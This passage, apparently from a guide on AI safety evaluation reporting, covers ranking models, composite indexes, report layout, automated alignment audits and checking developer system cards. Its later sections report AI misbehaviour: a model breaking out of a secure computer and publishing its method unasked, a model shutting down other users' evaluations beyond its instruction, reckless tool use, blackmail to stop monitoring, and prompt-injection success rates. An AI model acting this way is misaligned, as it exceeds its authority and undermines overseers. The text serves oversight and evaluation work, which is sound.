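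When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats each of the others. If there isn't one, the report can give a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. Only four datasets fitted one of the three patterns, but 40 had a consistent ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a useful shortlist. Chance also affects these results. When the researchers resampled the MMLU questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

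Many overseers don't need a ranking. Someone deciding whether to release one model has to compare it with a standard, which Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent. The theorem matters more to a customer choosing among a dozen models. That customer may be better off with a shortlist than with a single winner that depends on which other models were tested.

### An index whose scale keeps changing

An average with fixed weights gives stable rankings only while its components stay the same. Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index several times in 2026, replacing some of the tests and changing the weights of the four categories.

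| Version | Agents (later Knowledge Work) | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 (June) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 (October) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Version 4.0 dropped three older tests and added three new ones. The Decoder reported that the top score on the new version was 50, compared with 73 on the previous one. By August, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Because the test had become harder, a reader who compared the 73 with the 63 might wrongly conclude that the best models had got worse.

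An index has to change over time to keep separating the best models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed one science test because leading models were scoring close to the maximum, and put more weight on private questions that developers can't train on.

Changing the weights alone can change a model's total. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* includes a snapshot of version 5.0 in which Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, based on scores of 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. Applying September's weights to the same four scores would give 28.1. Version 5.0 also moved GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, from General to Knowledge Work, so a model's scores in both categories could change even if it gave the same answers.

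Artificial Analysis's largest Knowledge Work test rates models by comparing their work in pairs, so adding a new model could shift the ratings of older ones. To limit this source of drift in its index, the company freezes each model's rating when the model is added and converts it to a score on a set range. It can still change that range later as models improve.

A designer who has to change an index can print the version beside every total and run several of the same models on both versions, so that readers can see how much of a change in score comes from the change to the index. It also helps to keep running tests that are no longer in the index, as Artificial Analysis does with IFBench, which measures how well models follow instructions. In a safety report, critical failure rates are the most important results to keep measuring. If testers use the same prompts each time and print these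 rates separately from the index, an overseer can compare this year's model with last year's even if the index changes.

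## Laying out the report for its readers

After grouping and weighting the subscores, the designer has to decide where each one goes in the report. A board member may read only one page, while an outside researcher may want the result of every prompt. A report with several levels of detail can serve both, as long as readers can trace each figure on the first page back to the answers it is based on.

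### Three levels

| Level | Contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| First page | Results that could change the decision, important gaps in the testing, who ran the test | Overseers deciding whether to release a model, restrict it or order more tests |
| Table of subscores | Every subscore, with its number of prompts, number of failures and confidence interval | Safety staff checking the first page or planning a restriction |
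| Item-level results | One record per answer, with its hazard, language and outcome, and the full transcript where that is safe | Outside analysts trying other breakdowns or looking for causes |

The bottom level is useful because a subscore can't explain a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* that transcripts can help show why an AI agent fails, as well as how often. A failure caused by a crash in the test software, for instance, needs a different response from one caused by the agent ignoring its instructions.

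It is safest to build the report from the bottom up:

1. Put every result in one file, with its hazard, language and test settings.
2. Calculate all the subscores and intervals from that file. Keep a row for every failure on the overseer's list, even if nobody tested for it.
3. Apply the gates and the check for surprising results to the whole table, and mark every row that fails either one.
4. Write the first page from the marked rows and the untested ones.
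5. Check the first page against the table, and the table against the file. If the first page reports 20 failures, the file should contain the same 20.

### How a failure can disappear between levels

Averaging repeated runs can hide a failure from readers of the table. Suppose testers run a scenario five times and grade the harm in each run from 1 to 10. If the model does something terrible once, the grades might be 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the average of 2.8 looks mild. The table should therefore also give the highest grade, or the number of runs graded above some limit.

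Vague labels can also hide which test settings produced a score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found that three organizations had published scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A reader who sees only one of these scores might not realize that it depends on the settings. Reuel and colleagues store each score with a five-part address: the family of related benchmarks, the composite index it belongs to (if any), the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule. This lets a reader find exactly which test produced the score.

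The greatest risk comes in choosing which rows of the table appear on the first page, because the designer has to leave most of them out. She can choose rows by severity, by how well they represent the whole table, or by how well they distinguish one system from another.

### Choosing by severity

A report for a decision about one model should put the most severe results first. The designer already has a list of critical failures and a limit for each. The first page can list any that are over their limits, then any that need more tests, and then a single line for those that passed. If several are over their limits, the most harmful should come first, even if another has a higher failure rate.

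This method depends on the designer's foresight, so the page also needs the surprising results she marked in step 3. The method works less well for a customer who is comparing many models and has no particular failure in mind. That customer may prefer a short list that gives a fair picture of the whole table.

### Choosing a representative subset

Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Metritocracy*, use ideas from the theory of voting to define a fair picture. Suppose the full table *N* has *n* subscores, each of which ranks the same *m* models, and the designer picks a subset *K* for the first page. Let *C*(*N*, *r*, *a*) be the number of subscores in *N* that put model *a* in the top *r* places, and let *C*(*K*, *r*, *a*) be the same count for *K*. The subset satisfies *positional representation* for a group size *g* if, for every model *a* and every *r*,

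*C*(*K*, *r*, *a*) ≥ *C*(*N*, *r*, *a*)/*g*, rounded down.

In other words, for every *g* subscores that put a model in the top *r*, the first page must include at least one that does. Here is an example with six subscores and three models.

| Subscore | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | P | Q | R |
| Fraud | P | Q | R |
| Self-harm | P | R | Q |
| Privacy | Q | P | R |
| Hate | Q | R | P |
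| Weapons | R | Q | P |

Suppose *g* is 3. Every model is in the top three on all six subscores, so the page must show at least 6/3 = 2 subscores. P comes first on three subscores, so the page must show at least one of those. R is in the top two on three subscores, so the page must show at least one of those too. Violence and hate would satisfy the definition, and so would violence and weapons. Violence and fraud would not, because R comes last on both.

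Positional representation protects models from getting too little credit but allows them to get too much. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define a second property, *positional proportionality*, which limits both errors. Neither property guarantees the other. For every model and every *r*, the share of subscores that put the model in the top *r* must be nearly the same in *K* as in *N*:

|*C*(*N*, *r*, *a*)/*n* − *C*(*K*, *r*, *a*)/*k*| ≤ ε,

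where *k* is the number of subscores in *K*. For violence and hate, the largest gap is 1/6. Q, for example, comes first on a third of all the subscores but on half of those two.

This property also limits how much a model's average ranking points can change when only the first page is counted. If first place earns one point, last place none and the places between fixed amounts, each model's average over *K* is within ε of its average over *N*. The order of the models can still change. For example, with half a point for second place, P and Q tie at 0.58 on all six subscores, but Q leads by 0.75 to 0.50 on violence and hate.

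Procaccia and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm always achieves positional representation with a number of subscores at most proportional to (*n*/*g*) × ln *m*. The algorithm splits each model's placings, from best to worst, into bundles of *g*, then repeatedly picks the subscore that covers the most uncovered bundles. For proportionality, ln(2*m*)/ε² subscores are always enough. With 20 models and an ε of 0.2, that is 92 subscores, so the guarantee doesn't help someone with a table of ten. But ten subscores have only 1,023 non-empty subsets, so a computer can check them all.

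Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on three sets of real data: 141 tasks from BIG-bench, 34 tests from HELM (another collection of language-model tests), and 50 measures of patient safety in Californian hospitals. These sets already had published short lists of 24, seven and 12 entries, respectively. For each, the researchers found a shorter list with a stronger guarantee. However, they judged the lists by their own definitions, and the people who chose the published ones may have had other aims.

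These definitions have a serious gap for a safety report. They use only the order of the models, so P's last place on weapons counts the same whether it fails 3% of the prompts or 40%. Positional representation also keeps good placings on the page, but an overseer needs to see the bad ones. A designer could fix the second problem by ranking the models from worst to best. With a *g* of 2, the page would then have to include either hate or weapons, the two subscores on which P does worst. But a failure on just one subscore is certain to appear only if *g* is 1, which means printing the whole table.

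The designer can avoid this problem by putting the critical results on the page first and using the algorithm to fill the remaining space. Procaccia and colleagues show that their methods can extend an existing list this way. With these methods, the designer can also require the page to cover particular groups of subscores, such as each language. But the researchers warn that a subset chosen for today's models may not suit very different ones, so the designer should repeat the selection from time to time.

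### Choosing the scores that separate systems

A designer who wants to help customers choose a model could print the subscores that differ most between models. This can leave things out, as the automated audit Petri shows.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an audit that uses three AI models. An auditor follows a short written scenario and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the target, the model under test. A judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dozens of behaviours, or "dimensions". When Anthropic first published results, for 14 models, it put 12 of the 36 dimensions on the main chart and all 36 in an appendix. The current version has 38 dimensions, according to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

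*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) uses Petri to study models that learn to cheat on coding tasks and then start misbehaving more generally. It keeps eight of the 38 dimensions, chosen because they were relevant to misalignment and showed a "discriminating signal between models". Four of the eight are specific: deceiving the user, giving reasoning that doesn't match the answer, obeying harmful instructions from the operator, and helping users do harm. The other four are general, such as "concerning" and "disappointing".

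This filter suited their purpose of comparing versions of one model after different kinds of training, because a dimension that never changed would have made the differences harder to see. But on the first page of a safety report, it could remove the most serious results. Anthropic's *Scorer* lists the original 36 dimensions, and those missing from the eight include blackmail, self-preservation and helping terrorists. Jose and Stastny don't explain each omission, but these three are clearly relevant to misalignment, so they probably failed the second condition.

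A rare behaviour can easily fail that condition. Jose and Stastny used 101 scenarios. If a model attempted blackmail in one of them, it might score 10 there and 1 in the other 100, for an average of 1.09. A model that never attempted blackmail would average 1.00. The averages hardly separate the two models, although an overseer would treat them very differently. The attempt would also raise the score for "concerning", but a reader couldn't tell from that score what the model had done. (Jose and Stastny did test for blackmail separately, in a scenario where the model could use it to stop a new monitoring system.)

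Reporting the number of extreme transcripts avoids this problem. When Anthropic studied how often models reported their employers' wrongdoing to outsiders, it counted only transcripts that scored 9 or 10. It also warns that Petri's average scores mean little in absolute terms, because many scenarios aren't designed to provoke the behaviour being scored. A report's first page should therefore never present these averages as failure rates.

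A report can leave out a dimension that the judge still scores. Anthropic had the impression, which it calls anecdotal, that some extra dimensions made the judge more accurate. Without them, the judge sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, against its instructions, because it had no other way to flag something odd. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* also warns that changing the list of dimensions makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

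Some dimensions measure the quality of the audit itself. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises readers to check these first, because a low score for bad behaviour means little if the auditor never set up a proper scenario or the target realized it was a test. A first page based on Petri needs a line about these dimensions, even if they don't separate the models. For readers who want to check further, the judge explains every score above 1 and gives the number of the message that led to it.

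### One record with two views

Designers can also give different readers different views of the same record. Evaluation Cards, an online tool, does this for about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Its default "summary mode", for regulators and other non-technical readers, describes in plain language what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. "Research mode" adds technical details such as the scoring rule and the settings.

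Both modes use four signals to show readers what information is missing or doubtful.

| Signal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Are the basic settings available, so that someone else could repeat the test? |
| Completeness | How much of the expected documentation exists? |
| Provenance | Did the developer or an outside group report the score, and what are the benchmark's known risks? |
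| Comparability | Do scores from different groups or settings disagree? |

If any settings are missing, research mode lists them. Summary mode instead displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

When Reuel and colleagues grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one of the basic settings. That is important evidence about the field, but a warning on nearly every result can't help readers decide which ones to distrust, and they may soon ignore it. The comparability signal flags any disagreement above 5% without allowing for chance. If a model's true score is 90%, two separate tests of 100 questions will differ by more than five points about a fifth of the time.

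The completeness signal measures only documentation, so a thoroughly documented test can still be bad. Evaluation Cards also don't show whether a score is good enough for a particular use, so an overseer needs her own thresholds.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who work with evaluations. They give the number of interviewees as both 10 and 12, but their table lists 12: seven in North America, three in Europe and two in Asia. Seven had technical roles and five worked on policy, though three of those five also ran evaluations or led a team that did. All five policy workers said that policymakers have little time to piece together technical details and need clear conclusions. They also considered it important to know who reported a score, whether others could repeat the test and whether the scores were comparable.

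The comments on the tool were mostly favourable. One person who runs evaluations for a government agency called it "better than all of these other means" of reviewing results, and the head of policy at a nonprofit said it saved a huge amount of time. These comments are weak evidence that the tool improves decisions, because Reuel and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own networks and asked for their opinions without testing their decisions. A reader could save a lot of time with the tool and still miss a dangerous result. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what policy readers want than of what helps them. The researchers plan a systematic test of usability.

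### What to share, and with whom

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has published guidance on what evaluators should disclose. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is a Canadian government department) sets out a minimum:

1. the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to;
2. what the evaluators measured and how;
3. which model or system they tested, and with what settings;
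4. the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty;
5. any conflicts of interest.

ISED wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may not be any better. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal. The intervals for scores of 80 and 90 out of 100 overlap (71% to 87% and 83% to 94%), yet the difference between the scores is statistically significant, though only barely.

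The guidance favours openness, except for dangerous material, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that developers might train on. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who needs to know about weaknesses to fix them.

These levels of access don't match the three levels of the report. A member of the public might want item-level results, while a minister with full access might read only the first page. Evaluators can often publish the item-level file without the dangerous text, listing each prompt's number, hazard, language and outcome. Outsiders could then calculate their own subscores, although they couldn't check whether the prompts were fair. The first page should mention what the public version leaves out and who has seen it.

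### A first page for model B

Suppose Model B, the hypothetical model that failed 20 of 1,000 prompts, failed them all on self-harm, and the overseer's limit is a 5% failure rate on each hazard. Under the earlier rule for this limit, a model passes on a hazard with at most one failure in 100 prompts, fails with ten or more, and needs more tests for anything in between. The first page might look like this.

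| Model B | Safety test before release |
|---|---|
| Result | Model B is over the limit on self-harm. It passed on the other nine hazards. |
| Main problem | It gave harmful answers to 20 of 100 prompts about self-harm (20%; 95% interval 13% to 29%). The limit is 5%. |
| Where it happens | In all ten languages, with two failures in each. Restricting the languages would not solve the problem. |
| Other hazards | No failures in 100 prompts on each. The true failure rate on any one of them could still be as high as 3%. |
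| Options | Delay the release, or block the topic of self-harm and test the block. |
| Not tested | Long conversations, images, and access without the app's safety instructions. |
| Method | Testers sent single messages to version 1.0 in the developer's app. An AI judge graded the answers, and two people checked 100 of them. |
| Who ran the test | An independent laboratory. The developer paid for it. |
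| Total | 98% of 1,000 prompts passed. Do not use this figure to decide on release. |
| More detail | Page 2 has all 20 subscores. The results file has one line for each prompt. The public version leaves out the wording of the prompts. |

The total comes near the end because it is the most reassuring figure and the least relevant to the decision. The page also gives failures as counts so readers can see how much evidence there is.

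The 3% upper bound applies to one hazard at a time. For 95% confidence in all nine together, the bound would be about 5.1%, just over the limit. To get under the limit with that confidence, an overseer would need 102 prompts per hazard without a failure, instead of 100.

Models A and C also scored 98%, but their first pages would be different. Model A had two failures on every hazard, so all ten hazards would need more tests. All ten would also need more tests for Model C, but its page should start with the language in which it failed 20 of 100 prompts. Any subscore far enough over its limit should appear on the first page, whichever breakdown it comes from.

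### Testing the page before publication

The designer knows what the page is supposed to mean, so she can't judge how clear it is. A comprehension test with about 15 intended readers, such as board members or regulators who haven't worked on the report, takes only a few days.

Each reader should see pages for three models in random order: Model B, Model C and a sound model that passed everything. For each model, she has a few minutes to decide whether to release it, restrict it or order more tests. She should decide before she sees any questions, because a question about self-harm would point her to the answer. She then answers questions that test whether she understood the page.

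| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which results, if any, are over the limit? | Self-harm |
| Would withdrawing the model in one language solve the problem? | No |
| Has the test shown that the model never helps with fraud? | No, it could still fail up to 3% of the time |
| Is the model safe in long conversations? | Nobody has tested this |
| How many prompts in Hindi did it fail? | Two (from the table on page 2) |

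The last question checks whether readers can get from one level to the next. Opinions about the design can come at the end, but they shouldn't count towards the result.

The designer should decide in advance which mistakes are serious enough to require a new draft. Releasing Model B without restrictions should be one of them, even if only one reader does it. She can ask that reader which part of the page led to the decision, rewrite that part, and test the new version on different people. If a page would mislead 20% of its intended readers, a test with 15 people has a 96% chance of including at least one person it misleads. Even if all 15 get everything right, the page could still mislead as many as 18% of its intended readers.

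## Checking a report written by the developer of the model

Developers often report on their own models, which they usually want to release. They decide which tests to include and how to group them, so they can choose subscores that make a model look good. Such a report can mislead readers even if every figure is true and its first page passes a comprehension test.

### Improving the report without improving the model

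Suppose a model passes 96% of the prompts on violence, 94% on fraud, 90% on hate and 60% on self-harm. With equal weights, the average is 85%. The developer can raise this average in several ways without changing the model.

| Change to the report | New average | Lowest subscore shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 60% |
| Leave out self-harm | 93.3% | 90% |
| Add four tests that the model passes at 99% | 92.0% | 60% |
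| Split violence into three subscores of 96% | 88.7% | 60% |
| Merge hate and self-harm into "sensitive topics" | 88.3% | 75% |

If *k* subscores have an average of *A*, adding *m* tests with a score of *h* each gives a new average of (*kA* + *mh*)/(*k* + *m*). Ten extra tests at 99% would raise this model's average from 85% to 95%, although it would still fail 40% of the prompts on self-harm.

The developer can also change the list of subscores between releases. Suppose the previous model averaged 87% on the original four subscores and the new model averages 85% on them. If the new report adds the four easy tests, the new model's average becomes 92%, and readers see a five-point rise instead of a two-point drop.

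Selective reporting can raise a model's reported score by keeping only the lucky results. If a model has a true pass rate of 90% on each of 40 tests of 100 prompts each, and the developer publishes only the ten best results, those ten will average about 94%.

A gate on self-harm still works when the developer adds easy tests or splits the violence category, since neither affects the self-harm subscore. It doesn't work if that subscore is missing or merged with another, so the overseer also needs a rule about which subscores the report must contain. Each of these changes can have an innocent reason. A new test may cover a new risk, and merging small categories makes a result more reliable. The overseer can recalculate the scores on the old list more easily than work out the developer's motives.

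### Which metrics an evaluated party prefers to reveal

*Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the party under evaluation knows about a useful metric and the evaluator doesn't. In the paper's model, a customer offers a contractor a price for a job. The contractor accepts if the price covers her cost, which she knows and the customer doesn't. Before he sets his prices, she can tell him about a metric related to cost. He can then check it on every job and offer a price that depends on the reading.

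For example, suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each job is worth $120 to the customer.

| What the contractor reveals | Prices the customer sets | Contractor's average gain | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 for every job | $18.00 | $36.00 |
| Which jobs cost over $90 | $100 for those, $60 for the rest | $18.50 | $38.00 |
| Which jobs cost under $20 | $20 for those, $70 for the rest | $14.50 | $45.00 |

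The contractor gains from a metric that identifies the hardest jobs, because the customer then pays enough for her to accept them. She loses from one that identifies the easiest jobs, because he stops overpaying for them. Wang and colleagues prove this under certain conditions on the distribution of costs and the value of the job. The customer gains from either metric.

The contractor may also prefer a metric that is sometimes wrong. Suppose half the jobs cost her $20 and half cost $60, each is worth $90 to the customer, and she accepts any price that covers her cost. Without a metric, the customer offers $20 and she does only the easy jobs. With a perfect metric, he pays her exact cost for every job. She makes no profit in either case. If the metric is right 80% of the time, he still pays $60 for jobs labeled hard, which include a fifth of the easy ones, so she gains an average of $4 per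 job. The customer gains an average of $43, compared with $35 without a metric and $50 with a perfect one, so both do better with this metric than with none.

By analogy, a developer would be willing to tell an overseer which prompts came from professional attackers, since that makes a low score look better, but less willing to identify prompts that resemble the model's training data. It might also favor a vague label such as "adversarial", which makes some easy prompts look hard. The analogy is loose, because overseers don't pay developers for each test. Wang and colleagues also assume that the contractor can't lie, can't hide the metric on particular jobs and must decide whether to reveal it before she knows its values. A developer usually sees the scores before choosing which to publish, so it has more freedom to report selectively.

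### Display slots that stay empty

One way to limit selective reporting is to fix the amount of space for each result before anyone knows the result. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) analyses this rule for two advocates who want to move a reader's decision in opposite directions. Each advocate has its own results, which it can withhold but can't fake. If it withholds a result, that slot stays empty.

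Suppose each side has 100 results, of which 20 are nines and 80 are fours, so the true average is 5. The side that wants a high number shows its 20 nines, and the other side shows its 80 fours. A reader who averages the 100 visible results also gets 5. If each side could instead enlarge its chosen results to fill half the page, a reader who weighted results by the space they took up would get 6.5.

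This depends on having two opposed sides that draw on the same kind of evidence, many results, and a reader who ignores the empty slots. A developer reporting alone could show only its scores of 9, and such a reader would see an average of 9. Empty slots would help only if the reader took them into account. An overseer who counted every empty slot as a failure would remove the incentive to withhold, since no result could look worse than a missing one. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people were not sceptical enough about missing information, so each empty slot should be marked "withheld" or "not tested".

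An overseer could also reserve space in the report for a group that tries to show the model is unsafe. The group would need its own results and the right to publish them.

### When competition leads to better information

Competition between developers might also help, but only for some readers. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* models two sellers who each decide how much to reveal about their product, which is either good or bad. A buyer must choose one of the two products, and reading takes effort. When there is only one seller and the buyer can refuse the product, the seller never reveals everything.

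With two sellers, both may reveal everything if reading takes so much effort that the buyer wants to read about only one product. If the seller she reads about held something back, that seller would not win extra sales, because the buyer could read about the other product and choose just as well. Suppose the effort of reading is *k* times the squared change in her estimate of the probability that a product is good. When *k* is 1, full disclosure by both sellers is stable if each product starts with a 25% to 75% chance of being good. If that chance is 50%, the buyer reads about one product until her estimate reaches 25% or 75%, and then decides.

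Full disclosure is not stable when *k* is ½ or less. However much effort reading takes, there is another stable outcome in which neither seller reveals anything and the buyer doesn't look. The model also assumes sellers commit to a level of disclosure before they know how good their products are. The model fits a customer choosing between two AI models better than a regulator deciding whether to approve one, because the regulator deals with a single seller.

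### The 52 alignment scores for Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic publishes documents called system cards for its models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), and the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gave only selected partners access to Mythos 5.

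In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, the main alignment results come from an automated audit like Petri, in which one AI model probes another and a third scores the transcripts. The audit scores Mythos 5 on 52 behaviours. The table shows where Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as doing worse than Mythos Preview.

| Group | Number of scores | Worse than Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
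| Harmful behaviour and misuse | 19 | Helping with misuse, believing unverifiable claims of authority, continuing harmful text placed in its mouth |
| Failing to cooperate properly | 3 | Reckless use of tools |
| Misleading users | 8 | None named |
| Concerning actions on its own initiative | 8 | Whistleblowing, contacting third parties without permission |
| Reliability of the assessment | 5 | Illegible reasoning, talk of being in a test, consistency between runs, match between its views and actions |
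| Character | 9 | Supporting users' independence, admirable behaviour |

That makes at least 12 of the 52 scores, though Anthropic describes several of the differences as slight. Anthropic doesn't combine the 52 scores into a total, so splitting one strength into several scores couldn't raise an overall score. The number of scores on each topic may still influence readers, who see nine for character and one for self-preservation.

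One of the 52 scores, "wet blanket", is new. It measures whether a model is too discouraging or moralizing, and Anthropic says it shows the clearest difference in character between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, in favour of Mythos 5. A self-interested developer would add a test on which its new model does better, but Anthropic also made the audit harder by adding 86 scenarios that gave Mythos 5 good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work. Because the audit changed, readers can't safely compare June's scores with April's, but they can compare models within the June card because Anthropic scored the older models in the same audit.

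Anthropic also dropped results from another part of the card, for attacks by malicious users on a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. It now reports only prompt injections, which are instructions that outsiders hide in files or web pages for an AI agent to read. Anthropic notes the change in a footnote, explaining that the section is about outsiders. An overseer worried about malicious users has to look for evidence elsewhere in the card.

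### Where the bad results appear

Anthropic's summary of the June card includes several adverse findings, including worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals, and reasoning that is harder to read. Other findings come later. The summary of the alignment section, on page 100, reports that Mythos 5 is more likely than other recent Claude models to continue harmful text that someone has written in its name.

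The summary's most important omission concerns prompt injection. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against three models with Anthropic's safeguards on.

| Model | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing the web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.41% | 0.46% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | 5.11% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

Mythos 5 has a slightly better average than Opus 4.8, which masks the fact that attacks through the browser succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5. The card doesn't include these averages.

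The summary describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to the other two models and cites the coding and computer results as examples, but not the browser results. It highlights the record score on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Anthropic says Claude models have scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Continuing to run an old test is good practice, but a summary shouldn't put a test on which every recent model scores near the maximum ahead of one that the new model does badly on.

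The omission doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to hide the result. On page 97, it states plainly that Mythos 5 is behind both earlier models, and it reports that updated safeguards stopped every attack in all 129 browser scenarios. But those safeguards were not yet in use, so anyone about to give the model access to a browser in June needed the 6.5% figure.

### Fewer failures, but worse ones

An overseer can also misread a report in which every average has improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls the model the best-aligned the company had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but also says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice does because they hire her for harder climbs.

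Both claims can be true, because the harm a model does depends on how often it fails, how serious each failure is and how much people use it. Suppose an older model causes ten incidents in 100,000 sessions, each taking an hour to repair. A newer model causes four, but each takes 20 hours. The incident rate falls by 60%, while the total repair time rises from 10 hours to 80. If people trust the newer model enough to use it twice as much, the total rises to 160 hours.

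The real incidents came from a few dozen cases during Anthropic's internal use and testing, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secure computer and send a researcher a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher told the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic hasn't seen the final version behave this badly, though it says the tendency doesn't seem to have disappeared completely.

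The audit scores did not show how serious these failures could be. The problem occurred in long sessions on computers with network access, which Anthropic explains are hard to imitate in the audit. A report therefore needs a list of real incidents, with the damage each one caused, beside its test scores. The April card's abstract doesn't mention the incidents, but page 10 has a clear warning and the alignment section opens with a full account on page 54.

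### Is a 300-page report too long?

At two minutes a page, the April card takes about eight hours to read and the June card more than ten. Critics usually complain that hardly anyone will read that much before making a decision, and that a developer could hide a bad result in a document this long. A developer can reply that the summary gives the adverse findings and the rest lets outsiders check them.

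The reply is partly right. Most of the serious regressions in the June card are in one of its two summaries, and readers can criticize the browser result only because Anthropic printed the full table. That table might have been one of the first things cut from a 20-page report. But the browser result also shows why overseers can't rely on a developer's summary to include every adverse finding. The best remedy is a stricter rule for the summary. For example, it could be required to include every test on which the new model did worse than its predecessor by more than a set amount. Cutting detail from the report would make omissions from the summary harder to find.

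Even a complete system card is a poor basis for comparing companies. Anthropic designed its audit specifically for Claude models, so an overseer who wants to compare Claude with another company's models needs someone to run the same tests on both.

### Checks for the overseer

The overseer should agree on a list of metrics with the developer before the tests begin. The list should define each critical failure and set a limit for it. The report should include a line for every listed metric, even if the developer has no result for it. The overseer can treat a missing result as a failure until she gets a good explanation. The developer can add metrics later, as long as the report marks them as late additions.

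Next, she should ask for a record of what changed since the last report, including any metrics the developer added, dropped, split or merged. The changelog in the June card covers only corrections to that document. With a full record, she can compare the two models on the metrics they share. The record should also cover ratings given in words. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "very low" in April and "low" in its June summary. In September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it now considered the risk "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Without a definition of each rating, readers can't tell whether the change came in June or September.

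A report should give the denominator for every percentage, because the choice of denominator can reverse a result. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards for coding, the share of attacks that succeeded against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the internal outputs it monitored. The number of cases depends on the total, since this rate would mean fewer than 100 cases in a million outputs but could mean nearly 100,000 in a billion.

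A score can also average over cases where the failure could hardly occur. Anthropic's audit scores every transcript on almost every behaviour, so a conversation about personal finance counts towards the score for harmful sexual content. As in the earlier blackmail example, a serious failure then barely changes the average. The overseer should ask for the score on only the relevant transcripts.

She should also ask for the most harmful transcript for each critical failure, the largest falls in score since the previous model, and the most serious incidents in real use, then check whether each appears in the summary. She can also check which system produced the results. Most of the alignment tests in the June card, for example, used Mythos 5 without the safeguards that the public gets with Fable 5. A smaller set of about 440 investigations tested Fable 5 and found it less open to misuse than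 other recent Claude models. In more than half of them, however, the safeguards passed requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Someone other than the developer should repeat some of the tests. In Anthropic's own audit, its models did both the probing and the scoring, and Mythos 5 helped investigate itself. Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a separate set of tests with Petri, using judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Petri scores dozens of metrics, but Anthropic reports six from those tests. Mythos 5 generally did as well as Mythos Preview or better in the outside tests, but slightly worse on several metrics in Anthropic's audit. Independence alone didn't make the outside tests tougher, since they had about a quarter as many scenarios as Anthropic's audit and no real tools.

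Outside tests also can't show what a developer left out of its report. Anthropic tried to check for this by giving its model Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asking whether the alignment section was fair. The model's answer was yes, though Anthropic thought the review was slightly more positive than the model's own list of concerns justified. A human auditor with the same access would be more independent.

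If the overseer can repeat only some of the tests, she should start with the critical failures. She can choose the rest at random after the developer has submitted its results, so that the developer can't prepare for them. If three of 52 scores were false, a random check of ten would include at least one of them about 48% of the time, and a check of 20 about 78% of the time.
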